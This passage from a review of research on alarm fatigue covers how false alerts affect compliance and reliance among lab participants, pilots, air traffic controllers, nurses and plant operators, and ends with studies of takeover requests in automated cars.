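People might ignore unreliable alerts because they have come to distrust the system, or because they have decided that responding is not worth the effort. Wiczorek and Manzey tried to separate these explanations in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* Their participants match those in the chemical-plant experiment in number, sex and average age, so the study is probably a second analysis of the same people, not independent evidence.

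After the practice block, the students estimated how many alarms had been true. They also rated their trust in the alarms, and the analysis used the rating from just before the second test block. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher at both ends of the range, although it rose more towards the top. This doesn't fit with distrust being the main cause, because trust should then have been lowest where people answered the fewest alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mostly reflected how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is false nine times out of ten is more predictable than one that is false half the time.

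Response rates correlated more strongly with the students' estimates of the PPV (0.65) than with their trust ratings (0.35). A further analysis found no sign that the estimates affected responses through trust, so the students' beliefs about the alarm's accuracy seem to have influenced their behaviour directly.

People answered fewer alarms because they believed fewer were true, so this is still a cry-wolf effect. But a trust questionnaire would have misled a manager, because the students with a PPV of 0.1 reported more trust in the alarms than those with a PPV of 0.5, although they answered far fewer of them. A manager would learn more by asking supervisors how many of the last 20 alerts they think were true.

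The evidence against trust's role in how people respond has limits. The students rated trust on a single scale. They also had no access to the measurements behind an alarm, so they could not learn how the system worked. Some theories treat that understanding as an important source of trust. Wiczorek and Manzey also cite other experiments in which trust and responses were closely related.

The students estimated the alerts' PPV fairly well, though they overestimated it when it was 0.1 and underestimated it when it was 0.7 or 0.9. They made these estimates after 100 decisions with immediate feedback, which few supervisors get.

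### How strategies change with practice

In the chemical plant, differences between the groups grew from the first test block to the second. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, followed such changes more closely. Their 41 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while looking for people in sets of four photographs from a simulated drone. An automated aid announced "danger" or "safe" for each set, and 70% of its "danger" messages and 84% of its "safe" messages were right. The students had to learn these rates for themselves over 100 ten-second trials, with feedback after each one. They could check the photographs only by switching away from the tracking task.

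Students reported a threat without checking after 29% of alerts in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25. Schuler and Yang note that the average was moving towards the aid's real accuracy, as if the group were slowly learning to match it. But students were again split. The number who followed more than 90% of alerts without checking rose from four to about 16, while about 15 still did so for fewer than 10%.

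Students could score low here either by ignoring alerts or by checking the photographs before reporting a threat, so a low score does not show which they did. Some students probably decided the aid was good enough to follow, while others kept checking it. The students' tracking scores improved over the session, but their scores for finding threats did not, so they seem to have used the aid mainly to free up time for tracking.

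Experience can therefore increase compliance as well as reduce it, at least when most alerts are true. So a short test of a new alert can be misleading. A designer who had stopped this experiment after 25 trials would have concluded that people rarely act on an alert without checking. But even 100 trials took only about 17 minutes, and the same habits might not last for months.

### What workload adds

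Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bliss and Dunn (2000) in which a heavier workload from other tasks significantly strengthened the cry-wolf effect. This fits the argument that people weigh how much answering an alert will disrupt their other work, since the disruption is greater when they have more to do. But overload alone could produce the same result.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, show how much workload can matter. They had 39 student pilots fly a simulated unmanned aircraft, search for targets on the ground and watch gauges for system failures. There were ten failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. A third group got three false alerts and no alert for one failure, and a fourth got one false alert and no alert for three failures.

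| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alerts as errors | Mostly misses as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

False alerts barely affected the pilots when they had little else to do. But pilots with the aid prone to false alerts detected fewer than half of the failures that occurred while they were inspecting a target, and did much worse than pilots with no aid. Each pilot faced only a few failures under high workload, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between low and high workload is very large.

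Eye tracking showed that during high workload, pilots with perfect alerts first looked at the gauges 4.5 seconds after an alert, while those with the false-alert-prone aid took 16 seconds. That was nearly as long as the 19 seconds that pilots without alerts took to look after a failure began. Pilots with the false-alert-prone aid responded late both because they put off looking and because they then spent several more seconds examining the gauges to check whether the alert was true.

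At low workload, the false alerts appeared to slow people down by less than a second, so testing an alert only under calm conditions may understate how much false alerts delay people.

### Whether false alerts also reduce reliance

Most of these experiments show that false alerts reduce compliance. Researchers disagree about whether false alerts also reduce reliance, the willingness to leave a silent system alone. If they don't, as Meyer originally expected, a liberal threshold lets supervisors get on with other work until an alert sounds, because the system misses little. Some of this benefit is lost if false alerts also make people watch the system while it is silent.

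The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports Meyer. In the groups with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, between 86% and 98% of green lights were correct, and every student left alone nearly all the containers that got a green light. But the experiment could not have revealed much doubt, because a student could distrust a green light and still do nothing. The students had no gauge to check, so the only way to act on a suspicion was to rework the container, which would usually have been a mistake.

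Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a more sensitive measure. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Their measure was tracking performance, which should suffer if students checked the gauge while the aid was silent. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. Over 80 trials, 40 of which had a failure, the aid prone to false alerts caught every failure but also gave 32 false alerts. The aid prone to misses gave no false alerts but missed 32 failures.

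False alerts reduced compliance. Students with an aid prone to false alerts took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect aid. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures. The students with the aid prone to false alerts were apparently checking the gauge, since they reported a failure after 93% of true alerts and 35% of false ones.

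False alerts also reduced reliance. Before any alert or failure in a trial, average tracking error was 243 with the false-alert-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, though this difference was not statistically significant. With a perfect aid or none, it was no higher than 131. Misses, by contrast, had no measurable effect on compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid, presumably because they knew it never gave false ones.

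Dixon and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent, and they offer several possible explanations. False alerts are more noticeable than misses, so they may make the whole system seem unreliable. Frequent alerts may also disrupt other work by drawing attention away from it. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert, although Dixon and colleagues doubt this because the students' decisions took longer.

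It still seems plausible that students looked at the gauge before an alert, because the false-alert-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. A student who looked early may have expected an alert within seconds, without fearing that the aid would miss a failure. A supervisor who receives two alerts a day would have much less reason to prepare for one. Each group also had only about eight students.

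The eye-tracking data from the unmanned-aircraft study are similarly ambiguous. At low workload, pilots with perfect alerts spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges, while those with the false-alert-prone aid spent 11.3%, close to the 13% of pilots with no alerts. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alerts made pilots generally distrustful. But this aid also missed one failure, which may have been enough to make pilots keep watching the gauges. Its false alerts did not significantly reduce pilots' attention to the target search.

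Another objection to these designs is that they used extreme predictive values. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of the false-alert-prone aid's alerts were true, but the aid was always right when it stayed silent. The miss-prone aid had the opposite pattern. This makes it unusually obvious which output to doubt, whereas real systems usually produce both false alarms and misses.

Meyer's own group raised this objection and then ran an experiment without perfect values. Sixty students searched blurred images for a digit with the help of "target" and "no target" cues. A "no target" cue made students more willing to judge an image clear when the PPV was 0.95, but had no measurable effect of this kind when the PPV was 0.75, even though 90% of "no target" cues were correct in both conditions. Lowering the negative predictive value (NPV) from 0.95 to 0.75 did not significantly reduce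 compliance. The asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found therefore did not depend on perfect values.

Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, suggest that fear of missing something may explain this. They gave 72 students a similar image task and let them give up two points for a second look. Half believed they were screening for cancer, and half believed they were sorting two kinds of tissue. When the system was prone to false alerts, students in the cancer version often rechecked both "target" and "no target" cues, while those in the tissue version rechecked far less.

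The result is suggestive but not fully established. The effect of the cover story differed between systems, but the test for the whole pattern, which combined system, story and cue type, was not significant. The two versions also used different colours and labels. If the explanation is correct, false alerts should reduce reliance most in dangerous work, where designers are also most inclined to choose a liberal threshold.

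A result in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* favours Meyer's original view. Student pilots performed a tracking task while a display warned them of possible collisions with other aircraft. In the first experiment, the two-level version of the alert produced ten false alerts and ten misses in 80 events. In the second, a lower threshold produced 16 false alerts and four misses. Pilots complied less with the lower-threshold alert, but their tracking improved.

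These findings may differ because the experiments made different comparisons. Dixon and colleagues compared a perfect aid with one that added many false alerts, so there were no misses for those alerts to prevent. Wickens and Colcombe lowered a threshold, which added six false alerts but removed six misses. Based on the counts for their two-level alert, the PPV fell only from 78% to 72%, while the NPV rose from 71% to 82%. The improvement in NPV could have outweighed any damage the false alerts did to reliance.

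If an alert misses many failures, lowering its threshold can make its silence more trustworthy and free the supervisor for other work. Once misses are rare, lowering the threshold further may add many false alerts while barely improving the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that the automation is working properly when the alert is silent. Supervisors may then start to watch the system more, and the extra alerts will also interrupt them more often.

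## What happened in cockpits, control centres, operating theatres and process plants

Unlike the students in these experiments, pilots, controllers, nurses and plant operators work with the same alerts for years, and someone may die if they miss a true one. Some have become slow to respond, as the experiments predict, but others still respond quickly to alerts that are usually false.

### Early ground-proximity warnings

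In 1974, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first required airlines to fit a ground proximity warning system, which warns a crew that they are about to fly into the ground. The original system relied on a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground beneath it, so it could detect that the ground was getting closer but not that there was a mountain ahead.

Early versions of the ground proximity warning system gave many needless warnings, at worst on one approach in ten. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20* summarises a paper by Boeing's training department on how pilots reacted. People normally respond to a critical warning within one to four seconds, but flight and voice recordings showed that pilots took at least five seconds, and sometimes 15 or more, to respond to a "pull up" warning. They had begun to check their instruments or look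 outside before acting. In the unmanned-aircraft experiment, the student pilots whose aid was prone to false alerts lost time in the same way.

Boeing also attributed the delay to surprise. Most of the warnings came while a controller was guiding the aircraft by radar, so the crew had little reason to expect high ground and needed time to recover. Boeing could not compare these crews with others who had never had a needless warning, so nobody knows how much of the delay came from distrust and how much from surprise.

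Two accidents worried the NTSB. On May 8, 1978, a Boeing 727 descending towards Pensacola, Florida, hit the water after a "pull up" warning had sounded for nine seconds. The pilot barely changed the descent, and the flight engineer then switched the warning system off because he wrongly believed he had been told to. On April 25, 1980, another 727 hit a mountain ridge on Tenerife five seconds after the warning began. The pilot had applied full thrust and reversed the turn, but did not climb. The NTSB concluded that both crews could have avoided the crash by responding promptly and correctly.

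Only the Pensacola accident looks like a case of delayed response. The Tenerife pilot acted within five seconds but did the wrong thing, which may have more to do with training than with trust. Of 12 airlines whose procedures the NTSB examined, eight required an immediate pull-up, and only five of those specified how to fly it. One airline let its crews disregard a warning when a malfunction was "readily apparent".

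The NTSB asked the FAA to make every airline require an immediate climb at full thrust unless the crew could see at once that the ground was not close. Pilots would then not have to decide how much to trust the warning. The NTSB said design changes had by then almost eliminated nuisance warnings. The rule was meant to correct a habit pilots had learned from an earlier version of the system, which gave more of them.

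### Warnings from a terrain database

Later systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and runways, so they can warn of high ground ahead. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes a detailed study by the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, of nine accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. The older system would give 12 to 15 seconds' warning. The Volpe Center estimated that the newer one would have added more than 20 seconds in seven of the nine accidents.

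The extra time matters for crews who have learned to check a warning before acting on it. After a ten-second check, a pilot has almost no time left to climb if the warning gave 12 seconds, but can still escape if it gave 35. The Volpe researchers thought it reasonable to assume that the newer system could have prevented all nine accidents. That depends on the crews using the time well, and in two of the nine, crews had failed to act after a warning from the older system because they coordinated poorly.

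Warnings also became much rarer. FlightGlobal gives two estimates from the mid-2000s. The UK Civil Aviation Authority estimated about 26 warnings per million flights for British crews, and the manufacturer Honeywell estimated as many as 60 per million departures worldwide. Even at the higher rate, a pilot who made 500 flights a year would expect one warning about every 33 years.

Most of these rare warnings were still needless. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports that, in the authority's study of British operators between April 2005 and March 2006, false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones, which implies a PPV of about one in eight. The authority feared that crews would start to respond late, but in all 12 genuine warnings captured by flight recorders, the crew reacted well within the expected time.

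Twelve cases are too few to rule out an occasional slow response, but they suggest that a low PPV need not cause the delays seen in the 1970s. One likely reason is that these pilots had experienced very few false warnings. A pilot who gets one warning in a career cannot learn from experience that seven in eight are needless, and will probably do what the simulator instructor taught. The students in the chemical-plant experiment, by contrast, saw dozens of alarms in an hour and knew exactly how many were false.

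Honeywell later analysed warnings recorded on more than 18 million flights. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports that pilots most often responded in two seconds, whether the message was "terrain, pull up" or something less urgent. This held even for alerts about unsafe clearance from the ground, 57% of which were false, mostly because of faulty altimeter readings or failed switches on the landing gear or flaps.

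The two-second figure covers only the pilots who responded. Honeywell counted a response when the aircraft's nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees, and recording stopped ten seconds after the alert, so the data would not include the very late responses that Boeing had found. The data also don't show the weather. In clear daylight, procedures often allowed pilots to carry on if they could see the ground, so pilots who didn't respond might have been correct.

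False alerts can also cluster where a pilot flies often, which the average rate does not show. Almost half of the alerts based on the terrain map occurred because the destination runway was missing from the system's database. Usually, the airline had not installed the latest version. At a few airports, including Kos in Greece and Madeira in Portugal, some new Boeing 737s gave many unwanted alerts about descending too low, although the aircraft appeared to be on the right path. A crew that regularly flies one of those routes might learn to ignore an alert that most pilots rarely hear.

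Crews may keep following habits they formed with older warning systems. Gurney (2006), in *Delayed Pull-Up*, analyses a night approach in which a wide-body aircraft started its final descent too early. The crew got a "terrain, pull up" warning 250 feet above a city, about six nautical miles from the runway. They climbed, but only to 3,300 feet, which was still below the minimum for that part of the approach and about 100 feet below the top of a nearby obstacle. They flew level for another 1.5 nautical miles until a second warning apparently persuaded them to abandon the landing. Gurney suggests that they may have fallen back on advice for early systems, which let crews continue in clear daylight once they had verified that they were clear of the ground. His analysis doesn't include the crew's own account, so this is an informed guess.

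In an experiment for the FAA, *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested whether dismissing a single warning could similarly worsen pilots' responses to later ones. During simulator training, 19 of 38 commercial pilots got a terrain warning in a turn near a mountain ridge. The instructor immediately told them to carry on, adding that they should normally respond to such a warning. Later, all 38 pilots got an unexpected terrain warning during an approach. The two groups did not differ significantly in how fast or how well they responded.

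Afterwards, though, six of the 19 pilots said the training had made them confused or hesitant, and two of those six had responded substantially later. With groups this small, a problem that affects one pilot in ten can easily fail to show up in the average. The experiment also tested only one dismissed warning, with an explanation attached, which is much milder than years of false warnings.

### False positions and silenced alarms

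The newer terrain warnings have a weakness that the older ones did not, because they rely on the aircraft's position. Interference with satellite navigation, including transmitters that imitate the real signals, can make that position wrong. IFALPA (2025), the international federation of airline pilots' associations, explains that the system may then give false warnings or fail to warn of real terrain.

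About 900 flights a day meet such interference, according to a researcher quoted by the television station KEYT in 2026. Not all of them get a false terrain warning, but the interference makes these warnings far more common on some routes than figures from the 2000s suggest. The warnings can also come hours after the interference, when the crew is approaching the destination and has the least attention to spare.

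GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots* quotes an airline manager on how one European carrier handles false alarms. Crews usually recognise the first one quickly, but must still carry out the emergency manoeuvre and then analyse what happened. If the analysis finds no danger and the alarm recurs, they turn it off and rely on the remaining systems. An anonymous pilot also told KEYT that crews silence terrain alarms with a cockpit switch.

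Here the crew's distrust is well founded, and the carrier has turned it into a procedure. The rule protects the first response, which matters most if the alarm is true. But once the crew has silenced the alarm, it won't warn them if the aircraft really does approach high ground later in the flight. These accounts come from individual pilots and managers, and don't show whether crews on affected routes now respond more slowly to true warnings.

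### The altitude warning at Guam

Supervisors who have never ignored an alert can still miss a true one if their organisation has switched it off. Early on August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and to the other two crew members' failure to monitor it. It also found that the FAA had contributed by deliberately suppressing an altitude warning at Guam's radar facility and failing to manage the system adequately.

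The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-00-7 through -18* (2000) describes a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. A computer compares each aircraft's altitude on radar with the minimum safe altitude for its position. The warning is visual and audible, and the controller can then radio the crew.

The FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles. Three years later, its technicians developed software that blocked every warning within 54 miles. Warnings remained active only in a ring one mile wide, which covered less than 4% of the original area and did not include the airport. FAA representatives described the change as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, but could not document the specific reasons for it.

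The new software went into service in February 1995. FAA evaluators noted that July that the warning was blocked, but because the agency had no policy on this, they recorded it as information that required no action. The block remained after a software update in 1996. The next evaluation, in April 1997, didn't mention it. Flight 801 crashed four months later without setting off any warning on that system.

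After the accident, the FAA took only 17 days to adjust the software and restore full coverage. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, which the FAA was still working to reduce. If the technicians had left the warning alone in 1993, controllers might have learned to ignore it, and nobody can know whether the controller on duty that night would have responded to it.

The controller had handed the flight over to the airport tower that night but still had to monitor it on radar, and he did not. A second radar system, whose altitude warning still worked but made no sound, displayed an alert about six seconds before the crash and continued to display it for at least another 23 seconds. He did not act on it. By then it was almost certainly too late to save the aircraft, and he could no longer radio the crew directly because they had changed frequency. But the NTSB thought he might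 have seen the aircraft descending too early if he had been watching, and that an earlier reaction to its disappearance could have brought rescuers sooner. He told investigators he had been busy with other duties, but recordings show no radio or telephone activity from 21 seconds before the crash until well over a minute after it.

The suppressed warning shows how a poor PPV can do harm through an organisation as well as a person. A controller who ignores 18 alarms a day may still check the nineteenth, but a software block suppresses every alarm, and people who join later may not know it exists.

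### Controllers who act before the alert

The clearest evidence against a universal cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where conflict alerts warn controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined recorded flight tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 such alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

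Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, as the cry-wolf hypothesis predicts. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came, so the alerts they ignored apparently needed no response.

These alerts were much more accurate than many others, so the result does not prove that experts are immune to false alerts. False-alert rates of 28% to 58% correspond to PPVs of 72% to 42%, and in the tracking experiment by Getty and colleagues, quick responses still predominated at a PPV of 39%. The field and laboratory results therefore agree better than they first seem to. Neither result predicts how controllers would respond if only one conflict alert in twelve were true.

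The sample is also too small to rule out a low rate of missed alerts. If about 270 of the alerts were true and controllers handled every one, the real miss rate could still be around 1%, which matters when a miss might end in a collision. The controllers' advantage was smaller when the two flight paths were hard to visualise. They depended more on the alert system to find these conflicts, yet complied with its alerts less. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the system's rules, but suggested that designers might adapt it to help with these conflicts.

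### Operating theatres and intensive care

*The Wolf Is Crying in the Operating Room* (Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues, 2011) counted 8,975 alarms in recordings of 25 heart operations, an average of 359 per operation. About 80% of them led to no treatment.

Many of these may have been nuisance alarms rather than false ones, because an anaesthetist stands beside the patient and often expects a change that a drug or the surgeon's work has just caused. The count also can't distinguish alarms that needed no treatment from alarms the anaesthetist should have acted on but didn't.

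In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used video to measure how quickly nurses at a US children's hospital responded to alarms. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond when they had been exposed to more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

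A cry-wolf effect would produce this result, but so would overload. A nurse who has had many alarms in two hours probably also has sicker patients and more to do.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied why nurses go to some alarms and not others. In the Dutch newborn intensive care unit they studied, each infant has a private room and critical alarms go to devices the nurses carry. A camera on the patient monitor photographed the door every five seconds. Over 2,369 hours with ten infants, the monitors and ventilators gave 5,967 critical alarms, and the cameras captured 5,451 of them.

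A nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one came within 90 seconds after 26% of alarms, typically after 55 seconds. Most of the alarms ended before anyone could have walked down the corridor. Half of those for low blood oxygen lasted ten seconds or less, and half of those for a slow heartbeat lasted six seconds or less. The low response rate therefore doesn't by itself show severe alarm fatigue, even though these were the unit's most serious alarms.

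The odds that nurses would come when an alarm sounded were about 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and about 65% lower for a ventilator alarm. Nurses were also more likely to come the longer the alarm lasted. They responded faster to unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses.

Nurses did not always respond less often to infants with more alarms. A nurse arrived within 90 seconds for 8% of one infant's 75 recorded alarms and 16% of another's 1,284. If repetition alone had made the nurses less responsive, the second infant should have had the lower response rate. Ten infants are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is consistent with nurses judging each alarm by what they knew about the child.

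In a questionnaire, 56 of the unit's nurses said they look at the handheld device first and then use other information, such as the infant's history, to decide whether to go. Most considered the critical alarms clinically relevant, even though many of them required no action. They did not feel they got more alarms than they could handle in a shift.

Joshi and colleagues could not show that the nurses judged correctly, because they defined an alarm as relevant if a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds. This definition has the same flaw as the six-second rule for lane-departure warnings. They cite research linking oxygen shortages of more than a minute in very premature infants to death and disability. A nurse who waits to see whether an alarm stops by itself will usually be right, but will lose time in the cases that are serious.

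### What nurses report about themselves

Most research on alarm fatigue relies on nurses' answers to questionnaires rather than on observation of their behaviour. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Nurses in these studies reported headaches, exhaustion, anxiety and indifference to repeated alarms. In one study, 93% said that alarm fatigue led nurses to silence or ignore alarms.

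Bråberg and colleagues included relevant studies whatever their quality, so their review is suited to mapping the field, but not to estimating how often true alarms go unanswered. They also describe patients who died after staff had switched off an alarm or failed to respond to one. These cases show that the danger is real, but not how often ignored alarms lead to harm, because nobody writes up the shifts on which nurses ignored hundreds of alarms and no one was harmed. Michels and colleagues found that researchers often define alarm fatigue loosely, so two surveys that use the term may be measuring different things.

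*AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (Ali and Alharbi, 2024) reports a survey of 216 nurses at two hospitals in Makkah, Saudi Arabia. About 66% said they muted or deactivated persistent alarms, and 56% said false alarms had reduced their trust. Nurses who estimated that fewer than 30% of alarms were needless had an average alarm fatigue score of 27.6, compared with 35.4 for those who estimated more than 70%. Survey answers like these can be hard to interpret.

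The same nurses supplied the figures for both needless alarms and fatigue. Someone who is worn out may well remember more of the day's alarms as pointless, in which case fatigue would be raising the reports of needless alarms, rather than needless alarms causing fatigue. To rule this out, Ali and Alharbi would have needed to compare the scores with a log of the alarms each nurse received. Muting is also ambiguous, since a nurse may silence an alarm to treat the patient in peace.

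In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 nurses and five nurse managers at a large Beijing hospital. Most said that how fast they respond to an alarm depends on what could happen if they don't. One manager admitted to sometimes paying less attention because harm from alarms seemed rare. Another participant thought that junior nurses responded more slowly because they had less experience and often did not know what to do.

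Neither distrust nor habituation explains the problem described in that last remark. A nurse can believe an alarm, notice it at once and have time to deal with it, but hesitate because she doesn't understand the machine. More accurate alarms would do little to help the interviewees who said they had never had systematic training in alarms.

### Alarm floods in process plants

In an oil refinery or chemical plant, one fault can set off alarms on hundreds of connected pieces of equipment. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

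On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm that morning had disturbed the plant, and the operators spent the next few hours trying to regain control. The control system showed a valve as open when it was closed, so liquid built up instead of draining. It eventually overfilled a vessel in the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and about 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour escaped from a broken pipe.

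In its 1997 investigation report, Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if every alarm had been true, nobody could have read, understood and acted on each of them. The investigators also found that many were unnecessary and that the important ones were lost among them.

The rate of alarms alone is enough to explain the failure. A more accurate alarm for one tank would not have helped much unless the operators could have picked it out from the other 274. The operators may also have learned to distrust alarms, since people who see many unimportant ones on ordinary days have reason to give each new one little thought.

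Stanton, in *Alarm initiated activities*, explains that alarm floods are hard to manage because engineers need time to decide how to respond to each alarm. Control-room engineers told him that they acknowledge an alarm, then quickly decide whether to ignore it, monitor it, try a simple correction or look for the cause. Sometimes they try to cancel an alarm that may need investigation to see what happens.

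Even a simple alarm can take a while to understand. In one of Stanton's examples, an operator gets an alarm that a pump has overheated. The pump may be faulty, the vessel that feeds it may be empty, the supply pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have started the pump without opening the valve. The alarm is true in every case, but the right response differs. When many alarms go off at once, the operator must also work out which ones are consequences of others.

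People tend to handle faults one at a time. Stanton describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which participants who were dealing with one fault would not act on a second. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at a fault many times before intervening. Moray and Rotenberg thought people most likely delayed because they wanted to finish the first problem, not because they had failed to see the second or disbelieved it. This may be sensible, because someone who switches between faults can forget where they were. But it means that an unimportant alarm can delay the response to a dangerous one that comes after it.

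A log of acknowledged alarms is poor evidence that operators are coping. One press of a button is usually enough to acknowledge an alarm and stop the noise, so an operator could acknowledge 275 alarms in 11 minutes without learning anything about the plant.

### Why the settings differ

Controllers can see both aircraft on radar before an alert comes, so they often know whether it is true. This helps to explain why they could leave false alerts unanswered without apparent harm. Doubting the early terrain warnings was much more dangerous, partly because pilots in cloud could not see the hill. Checking a warning is useful only if there is time to do it before the hazard arrives. The crews of the 1970s had instruments to consult, but consulting them used up the seconds in which they should have been climbing.

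It also matters whether operators know about the problem before the alert sounds. If a controller has turned an aircraft away ten seconds earlier, the alert is a nuisance but does almost no harm. Anaesthetists, too, have often already seen or caused the change that sets off the alarm. But the crews who most need a terrain warning do not know they are too low. They have to believe something that contradicts what they think is happening, which is harder than confirming what they already suspect.

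Expertise helps people use this information, but it doesn't always make them more alert. Stanton cites an argument that operators who know a system well are less likely to discover an abnormal state, because they predict its readings from experience and stop looking at the current values. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a particular infant's oxygen has always recovered may be slower than others to notice when it doesn't.

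The two costs also differ enormously. An ignored terrain warning can kill everyone on board, while a needless climb costs some fuel and a few minutes, so an immediate response pays even at a PPV of one in eight. For a nurse, most ignored alarms end harmlessly within seconds, and each needless response means leaving another patient. The infants in the Dutch study averaged about 60 critical alarms a day. A nurse with two such infants would get about 40 in an eight-hour shift. If each trip to a room took two minutes, answering them all would use up 80 minutes, before counting any of the less urgent alarms. (These infants were chosen because they were likely to set off many alarms, so a typical nurse would have fewer.)

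Hospitals therefore could not copy the pilots' rule of acting first and checking afterwards until they had removed most of their alarms. The rule works in aviation because the warning is rare, the right response is nearly always the same, and the crew can carry it out from their seats, but none of these conditions holds in a refinery during an alarm flood.

Supervisors of automated systems vary just as much in how well they can check an alert. A pilot who gets a sensor-disagreement warning can often compare the two readings with a third instrument. A remote agent for a driverless car can see the road through its cameras, but was probably watching another car until the request arrived, and so has only just seen the problem. A radiologist who sees a low-confidence flag can study the image, but whatever made the software unsure may also make the image ambiguous to the radiologist. The reassuring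 result from air traffic control is a poor guide for the remote agent and the radiologist, because it came from people who were already watching the traffic when the alert sounded.

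## What happens with takeover requests and AI agents' requests for approval

Takeover requests from automated cars and AI agents' requests for permission to act resemble reliability alerts more closely than the alarms studied in cockpits and hospitals do. In studies of these requests, false takeover requests barely slowed drivers' responses, while most people who reviewed an agent's commands approved a dangerous one. But the drivers had received only a few false requests, and some of the reviewers had answered more than fifty prompts.

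### False takeover requests

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, gave 60 drivers aged 20 to 30 six simulator drives of 18 minutes each. After about three minutes of manual driving, the car drove itself and met one event a minute, 15 per drive. In each event, either an obstacle the system could not identify appeared ahead or the road was clear. A takeover request consisted of a spoken message and a flashing one, and the driver then had to change lanes to avoid a collision. Half the drivers also had to search for a Q among 99 Os on a tablet.

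In three of the drives, the system's errors were all false requests, and in the other three they were all misses. The system was correct on 93%, 80% or 60% of events, which works out to one, three or six errors per drive. Each driver therefore got about ten false requests over two days.

After a miss, drivers took 0.41 seconds longer to respond at the next takeover. After a false request, they responded 0.14 seconds faster, which could easily be chance. The test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 seconds faster to 0.16 seconds slower, so any delay from a false request was probably less than a fifth of a second on average. But this comparison covers only the next takeover, so it would not detect distrust that built up slowly.

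The slower responses after misses are puzzling. On Meyer's account, a driver who has seen the system miss an obstacle should rely on it less and watch the road more, and so should take over faster the next time. Chen and Liu think misses left drivers less ready to take control. Drivers may instead have checked the road themselves before acting on the next request. Data on where drivers looked might have settled the question, but Chen and Liu did not record it.

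Misses seemed to make drivers more careful in a 2019 simulator experiment on automatic emergency braking, which warns a driver of a hazard and then brakes. Each driver first had nine encounters, none life-threatening, with a system that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The system then failed to detect a pedestrian in the road. Drivers who had learned to expect misses were better able to avoid the pedestrian than the other two groups.

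The two results are compatible if misses make drivers check for themselves, because checking helps when no alert comes and may slightly delay their response when one does. The braking experiment suggests that a system that misses some minor hazards can keep drivers prepared for a serious failure. However, it provides little evidence about compliance, because the system gave no alert in the final test. Its warnings were also only loosely comparable to low-confidence alerts, since they concerned hazards on the road.

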